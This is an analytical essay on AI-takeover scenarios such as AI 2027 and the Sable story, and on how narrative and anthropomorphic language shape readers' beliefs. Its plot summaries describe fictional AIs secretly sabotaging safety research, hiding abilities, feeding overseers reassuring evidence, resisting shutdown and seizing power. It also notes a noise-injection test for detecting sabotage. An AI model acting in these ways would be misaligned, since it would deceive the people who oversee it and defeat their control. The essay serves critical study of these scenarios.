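Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and his co-authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his". *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, in the present tense and under dated headings. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5 while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and describes its goal as "predictive accuracy".

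The wording for the machines changes as the story goes on.

| Date in the story | System | How the narrator describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | It "learns" a "drive" to understand its tasks, with both words in quotation marks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Tests show that it might survive on its own after an escape, but not whether it would "want" to |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | "At the risk of anthropomorphizing", it "likes succeeding at tasks" |
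| October 2027 | Agent-4 | It "thinks about how much it could learn" if it directed the world's resources |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | "From Agent-5's perspective", a coup is possible but risky |

The quotation marks that AI 2027 puts around mental verbs mostly disappear as the story goes on. Some of this change is reasonable, since Agent-5 is a far more capable system than Agent-1. But the forecast becomes less certain over the same period. AI 2027 describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and an expandable box on Agent-4's goals acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" and offers "best-guess speculation".

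In some ways Agent-4 is less like a person than Sable is. It runs as 300,000 copies, and a single copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in ordinary research. Only the collective tries to preserve itself, for much the same reasons a company does. The narrator notes that OpenBrain's staff have started saying "Agent-4 thinks that" about the whole collective. The narrator uses the phrase too, though it obscures the unusual idea that a collective is doing the thinking.

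The narrator's knowledge also changes how readers judge the human characters. Agent-3, an older system that OpenBrain uses to monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if the copies had been subtly sabotaging it. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, though such probes also give false alarms. With DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

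In *AI 2027*, a committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which is hard to do on the evidence it has. Readers find the decision much easier because the narrator has already told them that Agent-4 is working against the company. In the race ending, the narrator also confirms after the vote that "the problem was real and the fixes didn't work". A real committee would never get that confirmation. *AI 2027* does describe a sign of sabotage that researchers could look for in a real system, by adding noise and checking whether it performs better. They could learn nothing from the conjecture that Sable leaves unproved in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

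The vote is also where readers choose between two endings, so the story's form makes the outcome depend on what people decide. Before that, spies steal Agent-2, the American president decides against nationalising OpenBrain, and the company's chief executive "feigns neutrality" while proposing a compromise that keeps research moving. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 first gains power through office politics, by arranging for the committee to see reassuring evidence. A successor built by the American and Chinese AIs kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, because people are in the way of its factories. In the other ending, people stay in control. *AI 2027* says in a note that this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

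Kokotajlo and his co-authors attach more caveats to *AI 2027* than Tegmark does to his story, and they give numbers. *AI 2027* allows for AI progress in 2027 to be up to about five times slower or faster than the scenario depicts. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the PDF edition, they admit that "much of this is guesswork". Someone who has heard only the title will remember the date without most of these qualifications.

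*AI 2027*, like Yudkowsky and Soares, compares forecasting a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Yudkowsky and Soares take the comparison to mean that the exact moves don't matter. *AI 2027* specifies them anyway, because having to be concrete made the strategic situation clearer, and it asks readers who disagree to write a different branch.

### What the writers changed to be believed

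In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the start of the first Sable chapter to the superintelligence of the third. They consider this version entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less believable.

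Their slower version gives Sable far more character. A sudden jump would leave out the theft, the scams, the friendships with lonely people and the sabotage of rivals. In the quick version, the company would also have given the fatal order, so the story would be closer to that of King Midas, with people at fault for what they asked for.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb as evidence that the world can change abruptly. The news was sudden, though thousands of people had been building the bomb in secret for years. The public might well experience an AI breakthrough in the same way, but the example doesn't show that the work itself would take a weekend.

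They made Galvanic careful for a similar reason. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have thought Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse. But the precautions also give Sable something to get around, which makes it seem more cunning than if it had met no resistance. The supplement also addresses the opposite complaint, that Galvanic isn't careful enough, and its short answer is that this is partly realistic.

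*Why did you pick this setup?* says that the story is set close to the present because that was easier to write, with fewer inventions to explain. It says the real future will probably be full of odd details that would look silly in fiction, and that leaving them out makes the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". For example, probably no one would have believed a story in which Sable was launched as a pornographic anime companion and won a defence contract, while Galvanic's most advanced chatbot still called itself Adolf Hitler. The piece says that all of this happened to the company xAI and its chatbot Grok.

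*AI 2027* similarly leaves extreme powers of persuasion out of its story because such claims invite disbelief, though it says a superintelligence might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Agent-5 wins officials over by lobbying them, and *AI 2027* says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at lobbying than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

Each of these changes makes the machine more believable and more like a person. It works at a pace people can follow, outwits guards and lobbies politicians. Some of the human character in these scenarios therefore comes from the needs of the plot. The writers expect something stranger, but that expectation is difficult to test. If strange details count as realistic and familiar ones as concessions to readers, no weakness in the story can count against the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this when they say that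 their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story that ends well.

### What happens when others retell the stories

Later writers tend to attribute more of the action to Prometheus than Tegmark did. Impett's review in *New Left Review*, *Prometheus Wired*, makes the machine the subject of almost every verb in its summary of the tale. Prometheus earns the money, publishes the films, feeds research reports to scientists, manipulates elections and finally "engineers the creation of a world state". In the original, the Omegas set up the accounts, launched the film company and passed on the reports. Naming only one actor helps keep the summary short, but it leaves out the people who gave the orders.

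SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* raises the ethical question of whether anyone should treat the Prometheus of the same prelude, which it calls an "advanced being", "like a prisoner". Tegmark's details about confinement make the question natural, though he presents them as security measures and doesn't suggest that Prometheus suffers.

Thompson's *AGI achieved internally* (2023) reprints much of the tale, replacing the Omegas with OpenAI or Google DeepMind and Prometheus with a future model such as GPT-7. Humans still play a large part, but the secret plan now reads as the work of real employees rather than an invented team.

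When Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* for the *New York Times*, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, one of his opening questions was when Skynet would be "fully operational". He was presumably half joking, but Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, is a poor guide to Agent-5, the AI in the scenario. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as "so darn lovable and wise" that even suspicious people relax. It is helpful for most of its story, so anyone watching for an AI like Skynet would be looking for the wrong behaviour.

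Kokotajlo's team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which governments take the lead. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The team had insisted that its first scenario, which Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people read, was not a recommendation. This time, Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team recommending "an international deal between all major world powers".

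The video version of Sable is the best-documented retelling, because AI in Context lists eight differences from the book and gives a reason for each. The team had 40 minutes for the story and the book's main arguments, so it cut parts of the plot, such as the several waves of the book's pandemic. The team also wanted Sable to resemble today's systems. In the book, Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 GPUs, something like 200,000 brains sharing their memories. In the video, it runs as many separate copies and reasons in tokens, the fragments of words that current chatbots produce.

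The team says it made these changes to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough, not to criticize the book's realism. This claim about present systems is stronger than the book's plot requires, so it needs its own evidence. The page accompanying the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists studies in which models resisted shutdown or schemed in tests, along with several critiques of the book. Such studies can support individual steps in the story, but they can't show that the steps would follow one another as they do in the video.

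The video's Sable reasons in words, which makes it less alien and the narrator's job more believable, because somebody at Galvanic could in principle read its reasoning. The video also departs from the book over the Riemann hypothesis, where the original Sable hides its ability most plainly. But the new Sable takes a more direct part in its own training. In the book, it plants thoughts in its answers and waits for Galvanic's engineers to unknowingly train them into every later copy. In the video, it adjusts its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. AI in Context gives simplicity and similarity to current AIs as its reasons, but the change also means that Sable takes a decisive step that the company takes in the book.

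## Psychological theories of why stories persuade and why readers see minds

Yudkowsky and Soares slowed their scenario down because they expected readers to find a faster one hard to believe. Psychologists have theories about why people believe stories, and separate theories about why people see minds in things. Either process can happen without the other, though they are easy to confuse when the story is about a machine. For example, a story about a murder can change readers' opinions about shopping malls, and people can see a cardboard triangle as a bully without changing their opinions.

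### Absorption in a story

*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling focus on the story's events. When people weigh an argument, by contrast, they test it against their own opinions and knowledge. Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers lose access to some of that knowledge and so argue back less. The story may also feel more like personal experience, and readers who have grown fond of a character may give more weight to that character's beliefs.

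In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The students rated how absorbed they had been and answered questions about the real world whose answers the story implies but never states, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed to go out unsupervised.

The more absorbed half of the students gave answers that fit the story more closely. The two halves differed by about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) on both topics, though the difference on the topic of psychiatric patients fell just short of statistical significance. In a larger experiment with 274 people, the differences were smaller, at roughly 0.3 and 0.16.

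All the students in the first experiment read about Katie's murder, so the experiment compared more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones. It can't show whether a story persuades better than an argument. People who already thought malls were dangerous might have found the story more absorbing. To check, Green and Brock asked 50 people for their opinions five to nine weeks before giving them the story, and those opinions didn't predict absorption. A fourth experiment gave better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs were less consistent with the story.

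The evidence that absorbed readers argue back less is weaker. Green and Brock had planned to count favourable and unfavourable thoughts, but readers wrote things like "Horrifying", which fitted neither category. In another experiment, highly absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story. That fits the theory, but people might also become absorbed because they notice few false notes. Readers who enjoyed thinking hard were about as absorbed as everyone else, so this trait seems to offer no protection.

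Plot also affects how absorbed readers become. Green and Brock wrote a version of equal length in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie the giggles. Its average absorption score was 62, on a scale from 15 to 105, against 74 for the murder version. The theory therefore predicts that the story of Sable, with its theft and pandemic, will absorb readers and change their beliefs more than the paperclip maximiser, which has hardly any plot. It doesn't predict that readers will see Sable as more of an agent, and an equally gripping story about a flood should change beliefs just as much.

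Yudkowsky and Soares may have been right that a believable plot helps. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who were more absorbed found the story more realistic. This is only a correlation, and being absorbed could itself make a story seem realistic. In a review of the research, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily", which leaves open how long the changes last.

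### Psychological distance

*Psychological distance* is how remote something seems from a person's here and now. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed a theory of it, include distance in time, in space, between people, and between the real and the hypothetical. They argue that people think about remote things abstractly and near things in concrete detail, and that concrete detail can make something feel nearer.

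For most readers, superintelligence is remote in all of these ways. It would be built in the future, in a data centre they will never visit, by engineers they don't know, and it may never be built at all. *AI 2027* makes it feel closer with dated headings and a committee vote. Bostrom's fable of the sparrows is set in no particular time or country. On this theory, it should be worse at making the danger feel close but better at teaching a general lesson, such as working out how to tame the owl before fetching it.

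As with absorption, the theory applies to the whole event and doesn't depend on anyone seeing a mind in the machine. A precise date is also a risk for the writer, because if it passes and nothing happens, readers may decide the danger is further away than they thought before reading the story.

### The identifiable victim effect

In October 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and her family received more than $700,000 in donations. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) points out that similar spending on preventive care could save hundreds of children. The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to respond more strongly to one described person than to statistics about many.

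The usual explanation is vividness, because people saw Jessica's picture and her parents' tears. Jenni and Loewenstein tested this explanation against three others. The first is that an identified victim is usually certain to die without help, whereas a statistical death is only probable. The second is that people decide about an identified victim after the accident, and about statistical victims before it. The third is that identified victims make up the whole of the group at risk. If 120 people die in a plane crash, they are a tiny share of everyone who flies but all of the people on that plane.

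Vivid detail had surprisingly little effect. In the first study, people rated how important it was to send a helicopter for someone injured in a road accident. One version mentioned only "a person", while the other described a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of the 85 people who rated both, 64 rated them the same, 13 rated the anonymous person higher and 8 rated the secretary higher. In a second study at Pittsburgh airport, Jenni and Loewenstein asked people about closing a road to protect a man trapped nearby by an earthquake. They told some people his name and job, mentioned his worried wife and included his photograph. These details did not significantly change support for closing the road.

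The share of the group saved made more difference. Forty-four people thought it more important to save all 25 people who died each year at one road interchange than to save 25 of the 50,000 who died each year on American roads, while 13 preferred the national programme. A similar test in the second study gave a weaker result in the same direction, just short of significance. Certainty mattered only in part of the first study, and people never rated acting after the accident as significantly more important than acting before it. Jenni and Loewenstein conclude that the share of the group saved is the main cause, though they allow that vividness might have mattered if the victim had been more sympathetic.

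Jenni and Loewenstein's explanation suggests that an extinction warning may not need a described victim, because the victims would be the whole group. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the victims this way. But they asked people how important it was to prevent a death, not how likely the death was, so their results provide little evidence about whether a story makes readers believe in a danger.

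The effect also concerns victims, while scenarios about AI mostly describe the culprit. Readers learn Sable's name and private reasoning, but its virus kills too many people for most of them to be named. If a vividly described machine makes readers more worried, sympathy for an identified victim is unlikely to be the reason.

### Ten steps and fifty routes

A detailed story can also distort a reader's judgement of probability. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one version about 85% chose the second answer,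 which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and this group gave a higher probability. Adding the invasion made the forecast less likely to come true, but it supplied a reason for the suspension.

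The problem gets worse as a scenario gets longer. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11%, but readers who find every step believable may give the story a much higher probability. In the invented chapter about the weather program Nimbus, the program cuts the error by only a tenth, which seems odd until the narrator explains that it wanted to avoid the accountants. The explanation makes the chapter easier to believe, although it adds another claim that could be false.

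The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each step is 90% likely, the whole sequence is about 35% likely, and if each is 95% likely, the sequence is about 60% likely. Nobody can estimate the steps of an AI takeover accurately enough to choose between 90% and 95%.

A defender of scenarios can reply that 11% is the probability of one particular path, which stands for many others. Yudkowsky and Soares take this position when they say they are predicting only the ending. A disaster can be quite likely even if each path to it is very unlikely. If there were fifty independent paths, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that none of them happens would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one. A critic who multiplies the steps in Sable's story and treats the result as the probability of human extinction is therefore also making a mistake.

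But the 39% figure assumes that the routes are independent, and in these books they are not. Nearly all of them require an AI whose goals conflict with human interests and which people can't control. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone builds one, and that if someone does, each route has a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others. Each route still has an overall probability of 1%, but the probability of disaster is now just under 10%, because none of the routes can happen without the AI. If the chance of such an AI is 50% and each route then has a 2% chance, the probability of disaster is about 32%.

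Adding routes therefore can't raise the total probability above that of the premise they share. To judge how likely the ending is, a reader should spend more time on the argument for that premise, in the first part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, than on whether Sable's virus is plausible.

### Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence

In 2007, eighteen years before the book about Sable appeared, Yudkowsky published an essay called "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots, treating films and novels as if they were historical cases. But a storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in its details, partly to make a good story, and doesn't say how probable any of them are.

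Yudkowsky also worried that a film can shape how people start thinking about AI even when they know it is fiction, so that they ask whether AI will be like the Terminator before asking what it might be like. Douthat's opening question to Kokotajlo about Skynet, though probably half a joke, shows that people still start this way.

Calling a scenario an example answers part of this criticism. If the argument in the first part of *If Anyone Builds It* holds without the story of Sable, then Yudkowsky and Soares have not used the story as evidence, and they can tell it without contradicting themselves. They make this clear by saying that the scenario "isn't a prediction."

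It is more doubtful that a fiction label protects readers. Green and Brock gave half their readers "Murder at the Mall" as a short story from a fiction magazine and the other half the same text as a newspaper report, with the source in bold at the top. They found no significant difference in absorption or beliefs. About a third of the readers couldn't correctly say afterwards whether the text had been presented as fact or fiction. Among those who could, the only difference was that readers of the "fiction" thought violence was more common.

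That experiment gives reason not to rely on labels, but it didn't directly test the ones on AI scenarios. It was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. Everyone also knows that stabbings happen, so a short story can reasonably remind people of a real danger, whereas people dispute whether the danger from superintelligence exists. And "this is only one possible path" means something different from "this is fiction".

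Even a reader who accepts the label will remember Sable more easily than possible paths that nobody has described. A second scenario with a very different path would probably help more than a stronger disclaimer. *AI 2027* partly does this by offering two endings, but both follow the same story up to the committee's vote.

### The film of moving shapes

Theories of why people see minds start from a different kind of evidence, such as the film Heider and Simmel made for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They moved cardboard shapes on a glass plate to make the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The triangles collide several times, the disc goes into the rectangle, and at the end the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

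Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 college women and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, nearly always people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room until she and the second man escape. The remaining viewer wrote almost entirely about triangles and rectangles, but called the large triangle "he" by the end.

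The most famous result, that viewers think the large triangle is a bully, comes mainly from a different group of 36 women, whom Heider and Simmel told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, all but one used words such as "aggressive" or "mean". The answers show how closely people agree about the triangle's character once told to treat it as a person, but that is less surprising than the first group's response.

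The women did not necessarily believe that the shapes had minds, either. One of them, plainly enjoying herself, called the small triangle and the disc "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt" and said the large triangle would be "hereafter known as the villain". Heider and Simmel use words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film, explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and hard to understand. Writers on AI give the same reason for their choice of verbs.

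Much of what the viewers said depended on how the shapes moved. They thought the large triangle was winning because it struck more often and drove the small one backwards, and they paired the small triangle with the disc because the two moved together. When Heider and Simmel showed the film in reverse to a third group, all but two of the 44 women still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One saw a man struggling with Fate, and another a prisoner escaping an executioner. Freire and colleagues report that in later studies, people saw goals and intentions even in simple patterns of motion.

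Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film watched shapes move and described them in their own words, while readers see no movement and are given the writer's words. The film therefore doesn't show that a phrase like "hungry for power" makes readers see a mind. If anything, it suggests that wording may matter less than critics think. A plain report that a weather program rented processors, lost its account and then rented from another supplier has the same kind of pattern as a chase, so readers might see an agent in it even without mental verbs.

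A researcher could test this by varying the verbs in one set of texts and the order of events in another. If readers respond to text as viewers respond to the film, a program that finds a new supplier after losing its account should seem more like an agent than one that rents from both suppliers at the start, whatever verbs the writer uses.

### The three-factor theory

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain why people see human qualities in some things and at some times but not others. Their theory, in *On seeing human* (2007), covers the "real or imagined" behaviour of nonhuman agents, so it can apply to a character in a book. It has three factors, one concerning what people know and two concerning what they want.

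The first factor is *elicited agent knowledge*. People use what they know about being human to understand unfamiliar things, especially things that resemble humans. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, lists body shape, voice and gestures among the triggers. A machine in a book has these only if the writer supplies them, but a name, a pronoun and a line of private thought may have the same effect. On this account, Sable should seem more human than an unnamed program that does the same things. The difference should be smaller for engineers who train such systems, because they have other knowledge they can use.

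The second factor, *effectance motivation*, is the wish to understand and predict the things around us. Treating something as a person is a quick way to guess what it will do next. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) argues that people anthropomorphise partly to satisfy this wish. The wish should be stronger when something is unpredictable and a lot depends on it, as with the machines in these books.

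According to the three-factor theory, worry could lead readers to see a machine as an agent. Readers who are anxious about an unpredictable system would have more reason to attribute a mind to it, even if the text that alarmed them contained no personification. Critics assume the reverse, that stories worry readers by making the machine seem like an agent. A survey finding that the most worried people also saw the most agency in AI would not show which caused the other.

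The prediction is harder to apply to Sable, because the narrator tells readers exactly what it is thinking and leaves them little to explain. The wish to understand should have a stronger effect in Tegmark's tale of Prometheus, where readers never learn what the machine wants and may supply a motive themselves. Withholding a machine's thoughts could therefore lead readers to imagine that it has more of a mind.

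The theory's third factor is *sociality motivation*, the desire for company, so lonely people should be more likely to see a person in a machine. This fits a chatbot, which replies to them, but it gives only a weak prediction for a book about human extinction. Sociality motivation might matter more for a friendly machine such as Agent-5, or for a reader who already talks to a chatbot every day.

Culture may change all of these predictions. Freire and colleagues describe research in which people judged interactions between humans and robots. Among East Asian participants, a stronger belief that nonhuman things have a spirit or a life of their own made people readier to see thought in a robot but had no effect on whether they saw emotion. Among Western participants, the same belief made people readier to see emotion but had no effect on whether they saw thought. The same translated book could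 therefore give East Asian and Western readers different impressions of the machine. Freire and colleagues also cite the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's view that human-like ideas spread well because they are easy to remember and pass on. That would help explain why Impett's summary of Tegmark's tale attributes so many of the Omegas' actions to Prometheus.

None of this shows that readers who see a mind in a fictional machine also see one in real machines. To follow the story, they have to accept that Sable has a plan, just as an audience accepts that Hamlet has one. Green and Brock's readers did apply a story about one mall to malls in general, so readers could also apply Sable's story to real AI systems. To find out, a researcher would need to ask readers about a system they use as well as about Sable.

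## Whether the books invent machine agency: critics and replies

Yudkowsky and Soares invented Sable and gave it a mind. Several critics think that writers on AI risk also invent minds for real machines, or for machines they seriously expect people to build, and that the case for alarm depends on this. The critics disagree about where it happens. Some blame individual verbs, others the habit of reading old novels as forecasts, and one reviewer a single short chapter.

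### Words that claim too much

The complaint about wording began inside AI research. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a label that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. Someone who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything.

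He did not object to such labels in ordinary programming. In a passage that appears in *Danger of suggestive terminology*, he calls it "liberating and enlightening" to refer to parts of a program by their purposes. For example, a routine called PRINT-INVOICE does print invoices. The labels become a problem when nobody knows whether the code can do what its name describes. The same essay credits Yudkowsky with a similar warning about suggestive names in "Dreams of AI Design", so Yudkowsky knew of the problem long before he wrote about Sable.

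McDermott's test also works on scenarios. If Sable is renamed G0034, the scene with the Riemann hypothesis reads, "G0034 solves a few of the problems and leaves the hardest one unsolved," and no longer contains a secret plan. The noise test in *AI 2027* would still be there after the same renaming.

The names of tests can mislead in the same way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures. When a program scores high, journalists report that computers now read better than people, although the program has only done well on a test described as a reading test.

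In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, the philosopher Adriana Placani (2024) calls human-like descriptions of AI systems a form of hype, because they exaggerate what the systems can do, and also a fallacy. Her examples of hype include a robot vacuum cleaner whose maker credited it with joy, desperation, fatigue and sadness. The fallacy can be a factual error, as when someone says "My car is angry at me", or an inference from too little evidence, as when someone decides that a robot is friendly because it waved.

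The difference between these errors matters for the books because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a writer can't get the facts of its inner life wrong but can still infer too much about it. Placani mainly objects to attributing human-like agency to AI. She argues that humans act intentionally, meaning that their beliefs and desires cause what they do, and that nobody could plausibly attribute such states to the AI of the time. She leaves open whether later systems might develop human qualities. She also says that the error makes the reasoning faulty but not necessarily the conclusion. Someone who distrusts a program because he thinks it is spiteful may still be right to distrust it.

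Nanna Inie, P. Zukerman and Emily Bender go further and propose replacement wording. Their 2026 article in *First Monday* sorts language that makes AI sound human into eight categories, ranging from thinking and feeling to names, pronouns and biological metaphors, according to Glessmer's (2026) summary, *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. They replace "speech recognition" with "automatic transcription" and say that a model "reflects" bias rather than "shows" it. Where a sentence makes the machine the agent, they advise making people the agent or choosing a less active verb, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".

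In a newspaper-style essay, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that sentences that put an AI system "in the driver's seat" hide what the people who build and use it have done. They also object to saying that a system "lied", because lying requires an ability to communicate and a choice about how to do it.

Their rewording works for the students, who decided to use ChatGPT and knew what they were using it for. It doesn't work for the weather company, where nobody decided to rent four hundred processors, and writing "the number of processors rose" instead leaves out the fact that the program ordered them. In the Sable scenario, the rule would produce the claim that Galvanic used Sable to steal Sable. The rule works when the system's behaviour matches the person's purpose, but the books are about cases where it doesn't.

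Some words have both a modest meaning and a bold one. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in an abstract reprinted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), and they include "agent" among their examples. To an engineer, an agent can be any program that takes a series of steps towards a task, but in everyday English it is someone who acts on their own purposes. A writer who argues only that a program is an agent in the engineer's sense can easily leave readers believing that it has purposes of its own.

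Critics have so far argued that this wording is often inaccurate. Finding out whether it changes what readers believe requires experiments.

### When "wants" is justified

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the best-known defence of such verbs, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He described three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer works from the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people can predict, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

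A chess program shows why the third method is useful. No one could predict Stockfish's next move from the voltages in a chip, and its programmers couldn't trace the code by hand during a game. But if an opponent leaves a queen undefended for no reason, any decent player can assume that Stockfish "wants to win" and "sees the queen", and correctly predict within a second that it will take the queen.

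Dennett did not think that this justified every such description. He joked that one could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description fits everything the lectern does, but it predicts nothing that we couldn't predict from its weight. Calling the vacuum cleaner "desperate" fails for the same reason if its low battery accounts for everything it does in that state. Saying that the weather program "wants" a lower error is justified if it leads a manager to expect, correctly, that the program will turn to a second supplier.

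Some limits of the stance matter a great deal for books about AI risk. One is that several different wants can fit the same behaviour. A program that rents processors might be steering towards a lower error, more processors, or whatever pleases the staff. An engineer could separate the first two by giving it a method that lowers the error with half the processors and watching whether it keeps renting. The danger in the books depends on exactly which goal a system has, so saying loosely that it "wants" something tells readers less than it seems to.

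The method also assumes consistent behavior. Chatbots have often changed their answers when a user rephrased a question, and an observer who attributes a firm belief to a chatbot that does this will predict its answers badly.

A more basic limit is that Dennett's argument depends on observed behavior. Stockfish's play over an enormous number of games justifies saying that it wants things, but Sable is an invented character with no record. The argument therefore supports the claim that if a system behaved as Sable does, people would be right to say that it wanted things, but gives no reason to expect such a system.

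Philosophers also disagree about whether a system really wants something just because treating it as having beliefs and desires successfully predicts its behaviour. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Placani requires mental states that cause the behaviour. Ned Block, a critic of views like Dennett's, imagined a machine that holds a normal conversation by looking up a stored reply to anything a person could say. It would be as predictable as a person, but few people would say it thinks. In this report's terms, Block and Placani distinguish goal-directed behaviour from intent, while Dennett does not.

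A writer can warn about AI without settling whether it really has agency, since the same behaviour is equally dangerous either way. Freire and colleagues recommend describing specific capacities, and "it finds another supplier when one refuses" would be an example. That sentence keeps the predictive value of the intentional stance without attributing hunger to the machine, which the stance never justified.

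### Butler's joke and the industry's responsibility

Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English, thinks that the fear of rogue machines began with people who missed the joke in Butler's *Erewhon*. In the novel, citizens argue for several years over whether to destroy a mangle, a pair of rollers that washerwomen used to wring out clothes, and finally rule that it is dangerous. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) notes that Butler described the whole debate in a preface as a "specious misuse of analogy". He applied Darwin's theory to machines because doing so was absurd.

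Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he mentioned *Erewhon*. In the 1960s his former colleague I. J. Good, who first described an "ultraintelligent machine", wrote that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. The director Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and researchers have since asked how close real computers are to HAL, the film's murderous computer. Heffernan describes a circle in which scientists inspire a film and the film then inspires scientists. She borrows the critic Frank Kermode's idea that a myth is a fiction people no longer treat as fiction, and she thinks superintelligence has become one.

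Her second charge is that believers in rogue AI have displaced their guilt. She argues that they can't face the environmental and social damage their industry does, so they unconsciously put an autonomous machine in its place. Her example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that a much smarter machine would be very good at manipulation. She thinks Hinton regards violence and manipulation as signs of advanced intelligence and projects them onto machines.

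The origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing argues that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. *Erewhon* only illustrates his conclusion. His reasons may be poor, but a critic has to answer them. Hinton also gives a reason in the interview Heffernan quotes, where he says that machines will have learned manipulation "from us". That is a claim about training data, and it could be true even if intelligence itself doesn't lead to manipulation.

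Displacement is harder to assess because it is unconscious, so people's own statements can't confirm or refute it. It also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. A man who worries about burglars to avoid thinking about his debts may still have a broken lock on his back door.

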